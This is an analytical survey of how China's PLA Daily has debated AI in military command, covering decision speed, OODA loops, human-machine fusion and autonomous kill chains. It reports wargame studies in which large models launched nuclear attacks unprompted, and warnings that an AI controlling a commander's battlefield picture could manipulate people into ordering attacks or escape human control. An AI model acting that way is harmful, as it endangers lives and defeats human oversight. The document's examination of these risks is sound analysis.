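# PLA Daily on AI in military command and battlefield decision-making

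## The newspaper and the terms of its debate

PLA Daily (Jiefangjun Bao) is the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, the party and state body that commands the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xi Jinping chairs the commission. On the newspaper's military theory pages, officers and military researchers have argued for most of a decade about whether artificial intelligence can speed up command decisions, how far a commander should trust its advice, and what it might decide alone. The articles are public and numerous, and foreign analysts rely on them heavily.

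The first issue came out on 1 January 1956. The commission's Political Work Department publishes the paper, according to East View's *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily) Digital Archive*. Its staff are serving soldiers and civilian employees of the military, and the military manages their promotions and ranks, according to State Media Monitor's *People’s Liberation Army Daily*. When Xi visited the newsroom on 25 December 2015, he told the staff that the military's newspaper "bears the Party's surname", as Cao, Luan and Li (2015) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *坚持军报姓党坚持强军为本坚持创新为要*. The paper is therefore not independent of the institution it covers. Its readers are mainly on active duty, though the public has been able to get it since 1987.

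### Who writes, and with what authority

The theory articles run under the title Military Forum (军事论坛), typically four at a time on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The page has standing columns, including one called "Contending Views". A series on intelligentized warfare (war shaped by AI) had passed 70 instalments by April 2023.

Most contributors teach or do research at military academies. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a study from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, cites authors from the National Defense University, the Academy of Military Science, the Army Infantry College and the Army Academy of Armored Forces. Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) with Rong Ming, was a major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. He teaches at the National Defense University, which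 trains the most senior commanders.

Even so, a signed article commits its authors and, more loosely, the editors who approved it, but it is not an order. Rong and Hu ask whether commanders could give artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine on a par with humans) the authority to fire weapons. They give an objection to each answer and leave the question open, which a regulation would not do.

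Other texts have more authority, and *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025), a study of Chinese command systems, draws on several of them. An editorial comment of 21 February 2025 on the PLA's information networks is signed "PLA Daily Commentator" instead of with a person's name, so it gives the newspaper's own position. The Central Military Commission has issued regulations on command automation, which are binding on the PLA. Doctrine, the approved account of how forces are to fight, is set out in documents such as the Joint Operations Outline. The newspaper reviewed the outline's first year of trial use in January 2022.

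Books on strategy fall somewhere in between. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, interprets the 2020 edition of the National Defense University's *The Science of Military Strategy* as a change in doctrine that made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. But Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, wrote that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan, and called the theorists' writings "not authoritative". These judgments are compatible because a university can teach a concept before the commission has settled what it means.

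### The vocabulary

*Intelligentized warfare* (智能化战争) is the Chinese term for war shaped by AI, the stage after "informationized" war, which runs on networks and data. In one example, a swarm of drones divides up its targets while a single operator oversees the swarm. Contributors use the phrase "form of war" in a strict sense. One contributor to PLA Daily (2019) held that a new form exists only once weapons technology, the organisation of forces and the way of fighting have all changed in turn, with technology as the decisive mark. By that test, the wars of 2019 were still informationized, though intelligent features were becoming more visible.

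*Command and control* means deciding what forces are to do, then directing and correcting them as they do it. In PLA Daily (2021), a contributor divided precision strikes into four steps (find and identify the target, track it, strike it, assess the effect) and wrote that command and control runs through all of them. For example, a commander picks out an enemy radar, keeps a drone over it, orders a missile strike, and orders another if the radar is still transmitting. Military writers call the four-step sequence a *kill chain*.

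The *OODA loop* is the repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For example, a fighter pilot sees an aircraft, works out that it is hostile, chooses to attack and fires, then has to start again because the other pilot has moved. Writers in Military Forum measure progress by how long the loop takes. In May 2021, one of them wrote that it took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War and ten minutes in the 2003 Iraq War (PLA Daily, 2021).

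*Decision support* is software that sorts information, drafts options or predicts outcomes for a commander, who still makes the decision. For example, a program might rank three missile batteries by the damage each would do, and an officer would then choose one.

A warship's missile defences illustrate the last set of terms. With a human *in the loop*, an officer approves every launch. With a human *on the loop*, the system fires by itself, but an officer watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system fires without human involvement once the crew has switched it on.

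### How AI in command became a subject

Chinese interest in using machines for command is much older than the interest in AI. Kania traces it to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in "command automation" for the Second Artillery, as the missile force was then called. In 1978 the commission decided to extend the work to the whole military. The Gulf War and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo made the work more urgent in the 1990s, and by the early 2000s the main problem was that the services' systems could not share information. The military had therefore spent decades treating command largely as an engineering problem before it took up AI.

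From 2015 Chinese military leaders also spoke openly of "five incapables" among their officers: some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, looked at 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily, and found none that argued for AI as a remedy for these failings.

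The AI debate usually starts with the March 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) reports that the result led to high-level PLA seminars, and that strategists took it as evidence that a machine could handle the kind of analysis that command requires. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*, wargamers drew the narrower lesson that a program could invent tactics better than a human player's.

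The AlphaGo match probably sped up a discussion that was already under way, but whether it prompted the newspaper's early articles is harder to establish. PLA Daily had published a piece by Pang Hongliang on the dawn of an "intelligentized" military revolution on 28 January 2016, more than a month before the match. The two Chinese texts of 2016 that Kania's later study cites on AI in command appeared elsewhere, in the journal *China Military Science* and in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The *Qiushi* text came from the commission's Joint Staff Department, which gives it more weight than any signed column. Early PLA thinking also drew on close study of the Third Offset, a US programme to keep a military lead through new technology, according to an essay in The Strategy Bridge, *数字化*.

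The subject then became politically safe, even compulsory. In his report to the Party Congress on 18 October 2017, Xi called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". By late November PLA Daily had published an article presenting algorithms as the way to achieve this.

On 26 July 2018, Li Shijiang, Yang Ziming and Chen Fenyou of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College published an article that defined intelligentized warfare, in Iida's translation, as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Later studies repeat this definition. The three argued that science changes weapons, that new weapons change how armies organise, fight and theorise, and that these changes together produce a new form of war. In their view, gunpowder and later steam power, which made mechanized war possible, had each done this,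 and they expected AI to do the same.

Four months earlier, also in PLA Daily, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College had described a less complete break, calling intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare", an outgrowth of what the PLA was already building. The disagreement bears on command. If AI only perfects the existing networks, a commander gets better staff software, but if it brings a new form of war, the structure of command may have to change as well. The historical argument cannot settle the question, because gunpowder and steam show that technology has transformed war before, not that AI will. In 2021, Pollpeter and Kerrigan still found no agreed definition of intelligentized warfare, and they thought the PLA would need one before it could write doctrine.

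### Counting the articles

How large is the discussion? The best figures come from Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined every military theory article in PLA Daily from January to December 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI, a little over a third. Takagi then counted the articles that pointed to each of four main uses:

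| Use of AI | Articles |
|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 |
| Cognitive operations (influencing what people think and feel) | 14 |
| Situational awareness | 10 |

Other articles dealt with training, logistics and weapons development. Decision-making was the most common topic by a wide margin, accounting for three in ten of the AI articles and about one in nine of all the theory articles that year.

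Takagi started with everything the newspaper printed, so the 132 articles can be expressed as a share of the total. This is an advantage over Pollpeter and Kerrigan's method of searching for articles that used the terms they were interested in, which is a sensible way to collect arguments but does not show how much else the newspaper was printing.

The survey covers only 2023, so it cannot show whether interest in AI was rising or falling. That year was also unusual because it followed the arrival of ChatGPT, which several of the articles discuss, and a Party Congress at which Xi used the word "intelligentization" three times. Takagi wrongly says the concept was not mentioned at the 2017 Congress, but Xi's report there included it. This error weakens the account of a sudden turn in 2022, though it does not affect the survey's counts.

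A count of articles also doesn't measure agreement. Some writers on decision-making expected AI to outdo most commanders, and Takagi reports a three-stage forecast that ends with AI dominating battlefield decisions. Others thought that current systems could only assist. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A year of articles shows that officers wrote about the dangers and that editors printed them, but not what the high command believes, let alone what it has bought. Narrower questions need their own counts, such as Jaehwan Lim's count of articles on commanders' authority.

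### The wider literature in 2026

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) give a more recent and broader picture in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, published in March by the US research organisation RAND. They reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, taken from news media and 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish, along with public statements by senior officers. They found that the literature focused heavily on kill chains, and that studies of AI in weapons far outnumbered those of AI in logistics. PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains, some by writers from operational units, including an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command.

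Gao Kai and Chen Liang, the officers from that brigade, use the term "decision-support system" for one that compares weapons, assigns the strikes and closes the kill chain "autonomously". This is not decision support by the ordinary definition, because it leaves the commander nothing to decide.

Wang and colleagues found that PLA units report using AI to manage warehouses, and that the press covers this in some detail. On using AI to speed up OODA loops, they found only conceptual discussion, with no concrete applications or publicised results. This finding covers only open sources, so secrecy could partly explain the lack of examples. The researchers also sometimes had only abstracts to work from, and they had no good way to tell important articles from minor ones.

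RAND's most debatable finding is that there is relatively little PLA writing on escalation, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It suggests that these may be blind spots, but allows that the discussion may be taking place in classified journals. The finding is plausible for the technical journals, because engineers who publish on target tracking have little reason to discuss such risks. It fits PLA Daily less well, because the theorists on the newspaper's Military Forum page discuss them at least some of the time. In May 2020 a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that AI could weaken or even end human supervision, and that it could make striking first more tempting by shortening an opponent's time to respond. Takagi found warnings of unintended escalation in the articles of 2023. Rong and Hu's article, which falls within the period RAND studied, raises both pre-emptive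 attack and the possibility that humans will be unable to control a more intelligent machine.

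## Decision speed and decision superiority

Many PLA Daily contributors want AI in command because they think people have become too slow for modern war. They argue that the OODA loop has shrunk from days to minutes, that staffs cannot process the incoming data in the time left, and that the side that finishes its loop first forces the other to react. They conclude that AI must take on some of the work of command. Few articles make the whole argument, so it has to be pieced together from several.

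### The argument for speed

He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong (2026), in *Intelligent Means Reshape the Logic of Breaking Command Nodes*, explain most clearly why minutes matter in a strike on an enemy command post. The longer the attacker takes, the more time the post has to move, go silent or set up decoys. In a traditional strike, several people have to make decisions one after another between confirming the target and firing, and the delays add up. With AI, the three write, a force can assign the weapons, plan the route and work out how to get past the defences at the same time.

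Suppose those three jobs take four, three and two minutes. They take nine minutes in sequence and four in parallel. If an officer then needs five minutes to approve the strike, the total falls from 14 minutes to nine, and approval takes up more than half of the shorter total. Going any faster means cutting into the approval, so the argument about software becomes one about authority and whether a human check can work at machine speed.

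Several 2026 articles claim that staffs are overloaded. Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026), in *AI Reshapes the Command Support System of Modern War*, write that commanders have relied on personal experience and on staff officers working by hand. They argue that, faced with data from every domain of a battlefield, such a staff lacks computing power, struggles to work across the services and overloads its people. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026), in *Grasping How Combat Systems Evolve Towards Intelligence*, attribute the overload to earlier success, because networks now deliver huge amounts of data in real time but people still process it manually. They expect AI inside the OODA loop to speed up decisions across the whole force. They also think drone swarms behave too unpredictably for plans prepared in advance, so only better AI can counter AI.

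In a 2021 PLA Daily article on protecting troops, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao argued that a unit that has just won a local fight should scatter before the enemy can complete an OODA loop in response, so that the unit is gone by the time the enemy fires. If this keeps happening, the enemy is always responding to the previous move. Takagi found much the same reasoning in the 2023 articles, whose contributors expected rapid decisions to bring rapid action, and rapid action to win the initiative.

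Even if time is short, staffs are overloaded and finishing first is valuable, it doesn't necessarily follow that AI is the remedy. AI helps only if a machine can do the slow part of the decision loop and the time saved outweighs any loss in decision quality.

### What decision superiority means

Decision superiority means making sound decisions sooner than the opponent can, so that the opponent is always reacting. Unlike speed, it is relative to the opponent. A staff that cuts its planning time from ten hours to five is faster than before, but it has no decision superiority over an opponent who needs three.

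A side can also gain superiority by slowing the opponent down, without speeding up itself. He, Xu and Liu write that a strike on a command post is meant more to stop the enemy's system from making decisions than to destroy the building. Camouflage costs less and has a similar effect, because an opponent who cannot tell real targets from false ones has to keep looking.

Having more information is a separate advantage from deciding faster, and a side with the best sensors can still decide late. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) listed data, computing power and algorithms as separate advantages that a force must build and feed into the OODA loop. The contributor put control of data first but still wanted computing power to connect and interpret isolated reports. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002), the US military was better at collecting data than at making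 it usable.

Extra speed also stops helping at some point. In the 1991 Gulf War, US pilots failed to catch Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers because finding one took longer than the crew needed to fire and drive away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). If a launcher is exposed for 15 minutes, cutting the attacker's time from 20 minutes to 12 lets the attacker hit it before it leaves. Cutting the time again to six minutes adds no advantage against that launcher, and it removes six minutes that an officer might have used to check that the target was a launcher.

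### From three days to near real time

The best-known numbers behind the argument appeared in "Beware the New Challenges of Intelligentized Operations" (警惕智能化作战新挑战), by Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu, on 18 May 2021. The article presents them as the length of the OODA loop in five wars and concludes that war is entering an age of "instant kills". It gives no source for any of them.

| War | Length of the loop as printed | Fall from the previous war |
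|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24-fold |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | about 9.5-fold |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | 1.9-fold |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | near real time | no figure to compare |

The time fell from three days in 1991 to 10 minutes in 2003, a 432-fold reduction. It had already fallen to three hours by the Kosovo war, so most of the hours saved came early.

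The evidence suggests that these figures mostly measure the time from spotting a target to striking it, rather than how long a commander takes to decide. The 19-minute figure probably comes from a single air strike in Afghanistan that Air & Space Forces Magazine described in February 2002. A forward air controller saw Taliban troops and tanks massed on a ridge, measured their position with a laser range finder and sent the coordinates to the command centre, which passed them to a B-52 bomber already overhead. The bombs hit 19 minutes later. The magazine chose the strike as an example of how quick targeting can be, and added that most targeting took much longer.

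The ten-minute figure also seems to be American in origin. By early 2002, General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force, was saying that the "kill chain" could be cut to ten minutes or less, counted from when a sensor spots the target to when a shooter locks on to it. Ten minutes was therefore an American goal before the invasion of Iraq, and the 2021 article may have reported that goal as a result.

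Kosovo is the clearest example of the problem. Representatives of more than a dozen NATO countries voted on what to bomb, and approving a fixed target took 14 days on average, 112 times the three hours in the Chinese series. Both figures could be right, since a pilot might hit a tank within hours of someone seeing it even if approving a strike on a ministry building took two weeks. But only the 14-day figure measures a command decision, and the series leaves it out.

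Li, Zhang and Cao based the last entry in the series, "near real time", on drones that find a target and attack it themselves. But US operators could already fire a Hellfire missile from a Predator drone in near real time by March 2003, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By that measure, the US had reached "near real time" before the Iraq war, for which the series gives ten minutes.

The time a staff takes to write an order is a better measure of its work. In April 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy summarised an experiment at a US Army training centre in which AI tools helped a brigade staff produce an operations order in about 23 hours. The American officers who reported the experiment thought this was much faster than normal. It is still 138 times as long as the ten minutes it took to hit a tank in 2003, because planning a brigade's operation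 is a different job.

The figures therefore show only that some strikes have become much faster, which is a narrower claim than the one Li, Zhang and Cao made. They don't show that AI was needed, because the entire 432-fold fall came before modern AI. Data links were one cause. In one comparison from 2003, British Harrier pilots needed about ten minutes to find a target from spoken directions, while American F-16 pilots with a simple data link found and attacked a similar one in under a minute. Strikes also became faster because armed drones removed the wait for an aircraft and rules agreed in advance removed the wait for permission.

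The series is better used to show that faster weapons leave human deliberation as the largest delay. An hour of deliberation added just over one percent to the total time when a strike took three days, but it makes up 86 percent of the total when the strike itself takes ten minutes. This is a respectable argument for helping commanders think faster, but it doesn't show that AI can remove the delay, since no program would have shortened NATO's voting on targets in 1999.

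In a counterexample on the same page of the newspaper, Lu and Liu wrote that the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in the mountains and forests and kept more than 80 percent of its fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. If they are right, a three-hour loop did not beat an opponent that hid well.

Li, Zhang and Cao wrote a list of dangers. They called decisions based purely on a commander's experience "slow-witted", but they ended with the "black boxes" of AI, whose reasoning nobody can follow, and warned that risk rises with a machine's autonomy.

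### Foreign systems as proof

By October 2026, writers could cite real systems as evidence. Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College opened their article with a US Air Force experiment at Nellis Air Force Base, the fifth in a series of "sprints" on human-machine teaming and decision advantage. It tested whether AI could process large amounts of battlefield data, suggest actions and support command decisions in a simulated high-intensity fight. They gave no results, but the experiment shows that the US Air Force takes the question seriously enough to keep testing it.

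Li and Ji gave more detail on Ukraine, whose Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and open sources into one shared picture of the battlefield. They repeated a press report that ten Ukrainian drone operators using Delta had beaten two NATO infantry battalions in the exercise Hedgehog 2025. The result is striking, but it came from an exercise, and the Ukrainians had drones and battle experience as well as Delta. The shared picture also belongs to the observing part of the loop, so it may well speed up a decision without making it.

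Marichka, which Ukraine introduced in 2026, bears more directly on command. It works with Delta, compares the two sides' forces, estimates possible losses and draws several courses of action on an interactive map. Li and Ji wrote that it had shortened planning in brigades and regiments, though they didn't say by how much. The commander still chooses the target, the timing and the forces. If their description is accurate, Marichka is an ordinary decision-support system and their best example.

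Japan's "AI staff officer" is so far only a research contract, which shows only that Japan is interested. In March 2026 the defence ministry's procurement agency hired Fujitsu to develop a system in which several AI agents work together to reach conclusions for a commander. The budget is about 100 million yen, which is tiny for a military programme, and the work should finish before 2028. Li and Ji introduced the project as something to be wary of.

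The two writers inferred from these and other cases that AI had grown from an auxiliary tool into the "core" of command support, and that a force must keep up with the technology to be ready for future war. The cases show only that several armed forces are buying or testing software that gathers information and drafts plans, and that it seems to save time in the Ukrainian case. None compares a staff using AI with a similar staff working without it, and none shows that faster planning won a battle. All the cases are foreign. The RAND researchers had found no publicised case of the PLA using AI to speed up its own OODA loop, which may be why the newspaper's writers look abroad for evidence.

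### The war against Iran

In late April 2026, PLA Daily published a commentary calling the US-Israeli war on Iran, which had begun on 28 February, a "turning point", Liu Zhen reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (2026). The writers said the war was the first in which AI was used at every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning and assessing the results. They took this as practical proof of AI's military value and called its rapid adoption by the PLA "inevitable". Their advice to the PLA was mainly about situational awareness, including systems that warn of threats and predict an enemy's intentions.

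American sources confirm that AI was widely used in the war on Iran. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites US officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*), which is close to a textbook definition of decision superiority. Palantir's chief technology officer also made a version of the claim that this was the first AI-driven war, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), but Palantir sells Maven and so has an interest in saying so.

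The scale was unusual. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a single decision, because many crews strike at once and planners usually prepare first-day targets well beforehand. It also doesn't distinguish the contribution of AI from that of aircraft, missiles and control of the air.

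One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. *How AI is shaping the war in Iran* (Howard, 2026) traces the strike to outdated data. The case doesn't prove that AI caused the error, since human planners have bombed the wrong building because of old information before. But it shows why the definition of decision superiority needs the word "sound". A faster process leaves people less time to notice outdated data before acting on it.

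### Objections in the newspaper itself

PLA Daily prints doubts about speed as well as enthusiasm for it, sometimes in the same article. Li and Ji warned that when algorithms assess the results of a strike, their speed also magnifies the consequences of a misjudgment. They wanted human review and a traceable chain of responsibility to develop alongside the software.

Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao made the fullest objection in *A Dialectical View of Precise Command* (June 2026). "Precise command" is the idea that better data lets a commander control a battle in ever finer detail. Zhu and Cai accepted the aim but thought that officers could take it too literally. They argued that even with more data, the volume of information, the pace of events and the enemy's own efforts can create new kinds of fog of war. They concluded that precision is always relative to the technology and information available,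 and that a commander who waits for a complete picture will miss the moment to act.

This part of their argument favors speed, since they advise commanders to decide early on incomplete information. But it also gives less reason to hope that AI will make early decisions safe. *A Clear View of Uncertainty in Intelligentized Command*, published in November by another contributor, went further, arguing that technology had hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it from command.

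Zhu and Cai wrote that exact timing is useful only when it fits the rhythm of the whole operation, with reconnaissance, decision, movement, strike and supply keeping pace with one another. An armoured brigade that receives its orders in ten minutes gains little if its fuel takes six hours to arrive. They wanted commanders to set the tempo to suit the aim of the operation, which sometimes means slowing down. They also warned that a commander who can see every detail may interfere in all of them and stifle subordinates' initiative. That would slow the force, because junior officers would wait for instructions.

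Zhu and Cai worried that speed could produce bad tactics, but it can also lead to disastrous policy even when the tactics are good. One danger Takagi found in the 2023 articles was that military operations could move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis runs out of control and the war escalates without anyone intending it. For example, a ship's crew might respond to a radar lock within a minute, and the other side might respond within another minute, while both governments were still trying to find out who had fired first. Sheng, Liang and Song, who argued for AI in the OODA loop, warned in the same article that highly autonomous offensive weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and make misjudgments more likely.

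This objection is harder to answer than the others because better software doesn't remove it. Decision superiority works by denying the opponent time to think, and in a crisis the opponent's leaders might have used that time to decide to stop. An opponent who expects always to be reacting also has a reason to give local commanders advance permission to fire. Zhu and Cai's rule that tempo must serve the aim of the operation would address the danger if that aim included keeping the war small, but they wrote only about winning it.

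## Human-machine fusion and the reliability of machine advice

PLA Daily's contributors hope to keep decisions good as they get faster through *human-machine fusion* (人机融合), which means joining human judgment and machine computation in one command process. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026), in *Understanding the Cognitive Shift in Intelligentized War*, argue that officers need it because a traditional headquarters, even with its staff, only slightly extends one commander's experience.

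In decision support, a program offers options and an officer picks one. Fusion goes further, with the commander and the machine responding to each other. For example, a commander who suspects that the enemy will attack from the east tells the machine, which checks this hunch against the data and reports that the west is more likely, or proposes a plan that nobody had considered. The commander then thinks again. Zhang and Meng describe this kind of exchange and expect it to produce ideas that neither would have reached alone.

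Fusion is also different from having a human in the loop, which only requires that a person approve the action. An officer who approves a launch after two seconds at a screen is in the loop but has added almost no judgment. A commander could also spend hours planning a drone attack with a machine, then let the drones carry it out without further approval. The planning would involve fusion, but no human would be in the loop during the attack.

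### Quality for people, quantity for machines

Zhang and Meng divide the work with the slogan that the human brain judges quality and the machine judges quantity. Algorithms search huge amounts of data for patterns, such as an enemy commander's personal habits in intercepted communications, which frees people for strategic judgment, weighing values and creative thinking. In December, another contributor's article, *How Command Skills Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms* (2026), divided the work in nearly the same way and gave humans final responsibility.

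The line between quantity and quality is harder to maintain in practice. Counting the vehicles in a column is a quantitative task, and deciding whether the column is worth a missile is a qualitative one. A program that scores the column's "threat level" does some of both, because somebody had to choose how much weight to give each feature.

The same difficulty affects data filtering. To relieve overloaded commanders, Zhang and Meng want algorithms to rate each report for reliability and freshness, pick out what matters and remove the rest, leaving the commander a short, ranked list of intelligence. This would save a great deal of time, but the algorithms would determine what the commander thinks about before any human judgment begins.

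Their most interesting proposal is that a staff should settle for a satisfactory plan instead of searching for the single best one, because they think a modern battle has too many variables, changing too quickly, for the best plan to be found. The machine would list the possible plans and estimate the odds and likely losses of each, and the commander would choose the one that adapts best.

Suppose plan A has a 90 percent chance of success if the enemy comes from the north, but only 20 percent if the enemy comes from the south. Plan B has a 65 percent chance either way. If the machine estimates a 60 percent chance of an attack from the north, plan A's overall chance of success is 62 percent (0.6 × 90 plus 0.4 × 20), so plan B is slightly better. A commander following the older habit that Zhang and Meng criticise would predict the most likely enemy move, an attack from the north, and choose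 plan A.

A staff that ranks plans by their odds is still looking for the best one, but it no longer pretends to know what the enemy will do, which is a real improvement. However, its choice now depends on the estimated odds. Plan A becomes the better choice once the chance of a northern attack passes about 64 percent, so an error of five points in the estimate is enough to produce the wrong recommendation.

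Zhang and Meng also want to store the experience of past wars and exercises in a database that any commander can consult through a large language model. This is the closest thing in the newspaper's recent articles to a remedy for the "five incapables", the official list of commanders' failings, though Zhang and Meng don't mention the list. The database might help inexperienced officers a lot, but they would also be the least able to notice when the model had picked a misleading precedent.

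### One order, from intent to replanning

*The Inner Workings of Intelligentized Battle Management* (Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin, 2026) describes how an ideal system might turn a commander's broad intention into coordinated action by many units. It names no existing system. In an invented example, a commander tells a task force to keep enemy supply ships out of a northern harbour until dawn and to spare the ferries that use it.

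The system needs a common language before it can act on this order. Every sensor, radio relay, weapon and target gets a standard digital description of its abilities, condition and position. The system also separates functions from the equipment that performs them, so a missile battery on shore can use a frigate's radar as its own.

A planning engine then breaks the order into tasks: watch both approaches to the harbour, identify each ship, jam the escorts' radars, and stop the supply ships. It adds firm limits, such as a line that no drone may cross and an area where units must keep radio silence. This is the only step at which Zhang, Zhu and Chen mention a human commander. Even at this step, the machine has to interpret "spare the ferries" as a number, perhaps no strike within 500 metres of one. A commander who would have chosen two kilometres needs to see that number before the units receive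 it.

Next, the system publishes the list of tasks. Each unit assesses its own condition, the resources it would need to move and its risk of destruction, and the unit with the best result claims the task without a headquarters assigning it. Suppose that stopping a supply ship is worth ten points. A drone team has a 60 percent chance of stopping it and an expected equipment loss of two points, so it scores four. A missile boat has an 80 percent chance, but its expected loss is five points because it carries a crew, so it scores three. The drone team therefore claims the task.

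If the boat's expected loss counted for only three points, the boat would score five and go instead. Whoever set the points has already decided whether to risk the crew, so no officer makes that decision that night. Zhang, Zhu and Chen write that all units share one scale of values and one set of cost limits, but they don't say who sets them. Setting them is probably the most important human judgment in the process after the order itself, and it may happen months before the battle.

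Resolving conflicts calls for less judgment. If two drones are about to cross paths, or a jammer is about to blind a friendly radar, the units compare their timing, airspace and frequencies and make the least disruptive change, such as delaying one drone for a minute. A machine should be good at this, since the aim is clear and the result is easy to check.

Once the operation begins, each unit may change its methods within set limits. If fog covers the eastern approach, the drones can switch from cameras to radar without approval. Wider replanning starts only when a local setback passes a threshold and may endanger the whole mission. Losing three of five drones might pass that threshold even if losing one might not. Zhang, Zhu and Chen have the system start the replanning and don't require it to go back to the commander.

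The threshold is meant to catch setbacks, but some problems aren't setbacks. Suppose a ferry starts unloading cargo from a supply ship. Every unit is intact and every task is on schedule, so nothing triggers a new plan. But the commander's instructions to stop the supplies and to spare the ferries now conflict, and only the commander can say which matters more. A safer design would also send the plan back to the commander whenever the situation no longer fits the assumptions behind the order.

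### A forecast in three stages

Some of the contributors Takagi surveyed expected AI to take over command in three stages. In the first, AI would improve human decisions, for example when a commander analysing a mission asks a language model about similar wars in history. In the second, the model would draft reconnaissance plans, fire plans and eventually whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the third, AI would work through the entire process from planning to combat and dominate battlefield decisions.

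Under this scheme, Ukraine's Marichka, which drafts courses of action for a commander, already does part of the second stage. The process that Zhang, Zhu and Chen describe belongs mostly to the third stage, which would be hard to reconcile with the newspaper's repeated assurance that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suspects that the newspaper may no longer be able to keep that promise.

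The forecast went further than its evidence justified. Contributors in 2023 inferred that AI could surpass most commanders because it had beaten 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 percent in a biology olympiad. AI has improved enormously since then, but exam answers can be checked against a key, whereas a commander often cannot tell even afterwards whether another plan would have worked better.

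They also cited AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Zhang, Zhu and Chen similarly want software agents to invent tactics by fighting one another in a detailed simulation. Self-play works in Go because the program practises on exactly the game it will later play, but a simulated war leaves things out. If the simulated enemy never uses decoys, for example, the agents will learn tactics that fail against an enemy who does. Self-play is therefore a promising way to find new tactics, though success in the simulation is weak evidence that they work.

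Other contributors in Takagi's survey expected AI to approach human intelligence but not to surpass it in the foreseeable future. The contributors disagreed partly because they had different kinds of AI in mind. Those with the highest expectations of AI argued against judging future wars by current models, since larger models might gain abilities that smaller ones lack.

In January 2025, Rong and Hu considered artificial general intelligence. They accepted that it would make fewer mistakes than people and improve military intelligence, which should reduce miscalculation. But they expected its opacity, and the lack of practical experience with it, to surround commanders with a thicker "artificial intelligence fog". They also feared that precise predictions could make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

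Citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they also wrote that computers would not need to send killer robots, because they could get people to pull the trigger. A machine that controls what a commander believes about the battlefield could lead the commander to order an attack, even if the machine has no authority to fire. An enemy could also exploit this by faking the battlefield picture. Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard if the person giving it has no independent source of information.

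Rong and Hu cited wargame research, which they attributed to Cornell University, in which large models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. The simulations show that a model can recommend something catastrophic without being instructed to be aggressive, though they don't show what it would do inside a real command system, with people and safeguards around it.

Rong and Hu concluded that commanders cannot hand every ethical and political decision to AI. They wanted AI to be a creative partner that stimulates "tactical imagination" but remains under human control. They had just quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, but they did not explain how humans could keep control despite that objection.

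### What the newspaper describes in its units

PLA Daily's reports from military units are much more modest than its theory pages. In July 2026 Shi Zhipeng and Wei Qiaoqiao, in *Smart Terminals Reach the Front Line*, described a "smart brain" system for supporting flights at an army brigade's airfield. A fuel-truck driver receives a task on a handheld terminal, drives into position, refuels the aircraft and taps "completed", which changes the truck's symbol on a screen in the tower. An officer there can follow every vehicle and send orders by text, voice or video.

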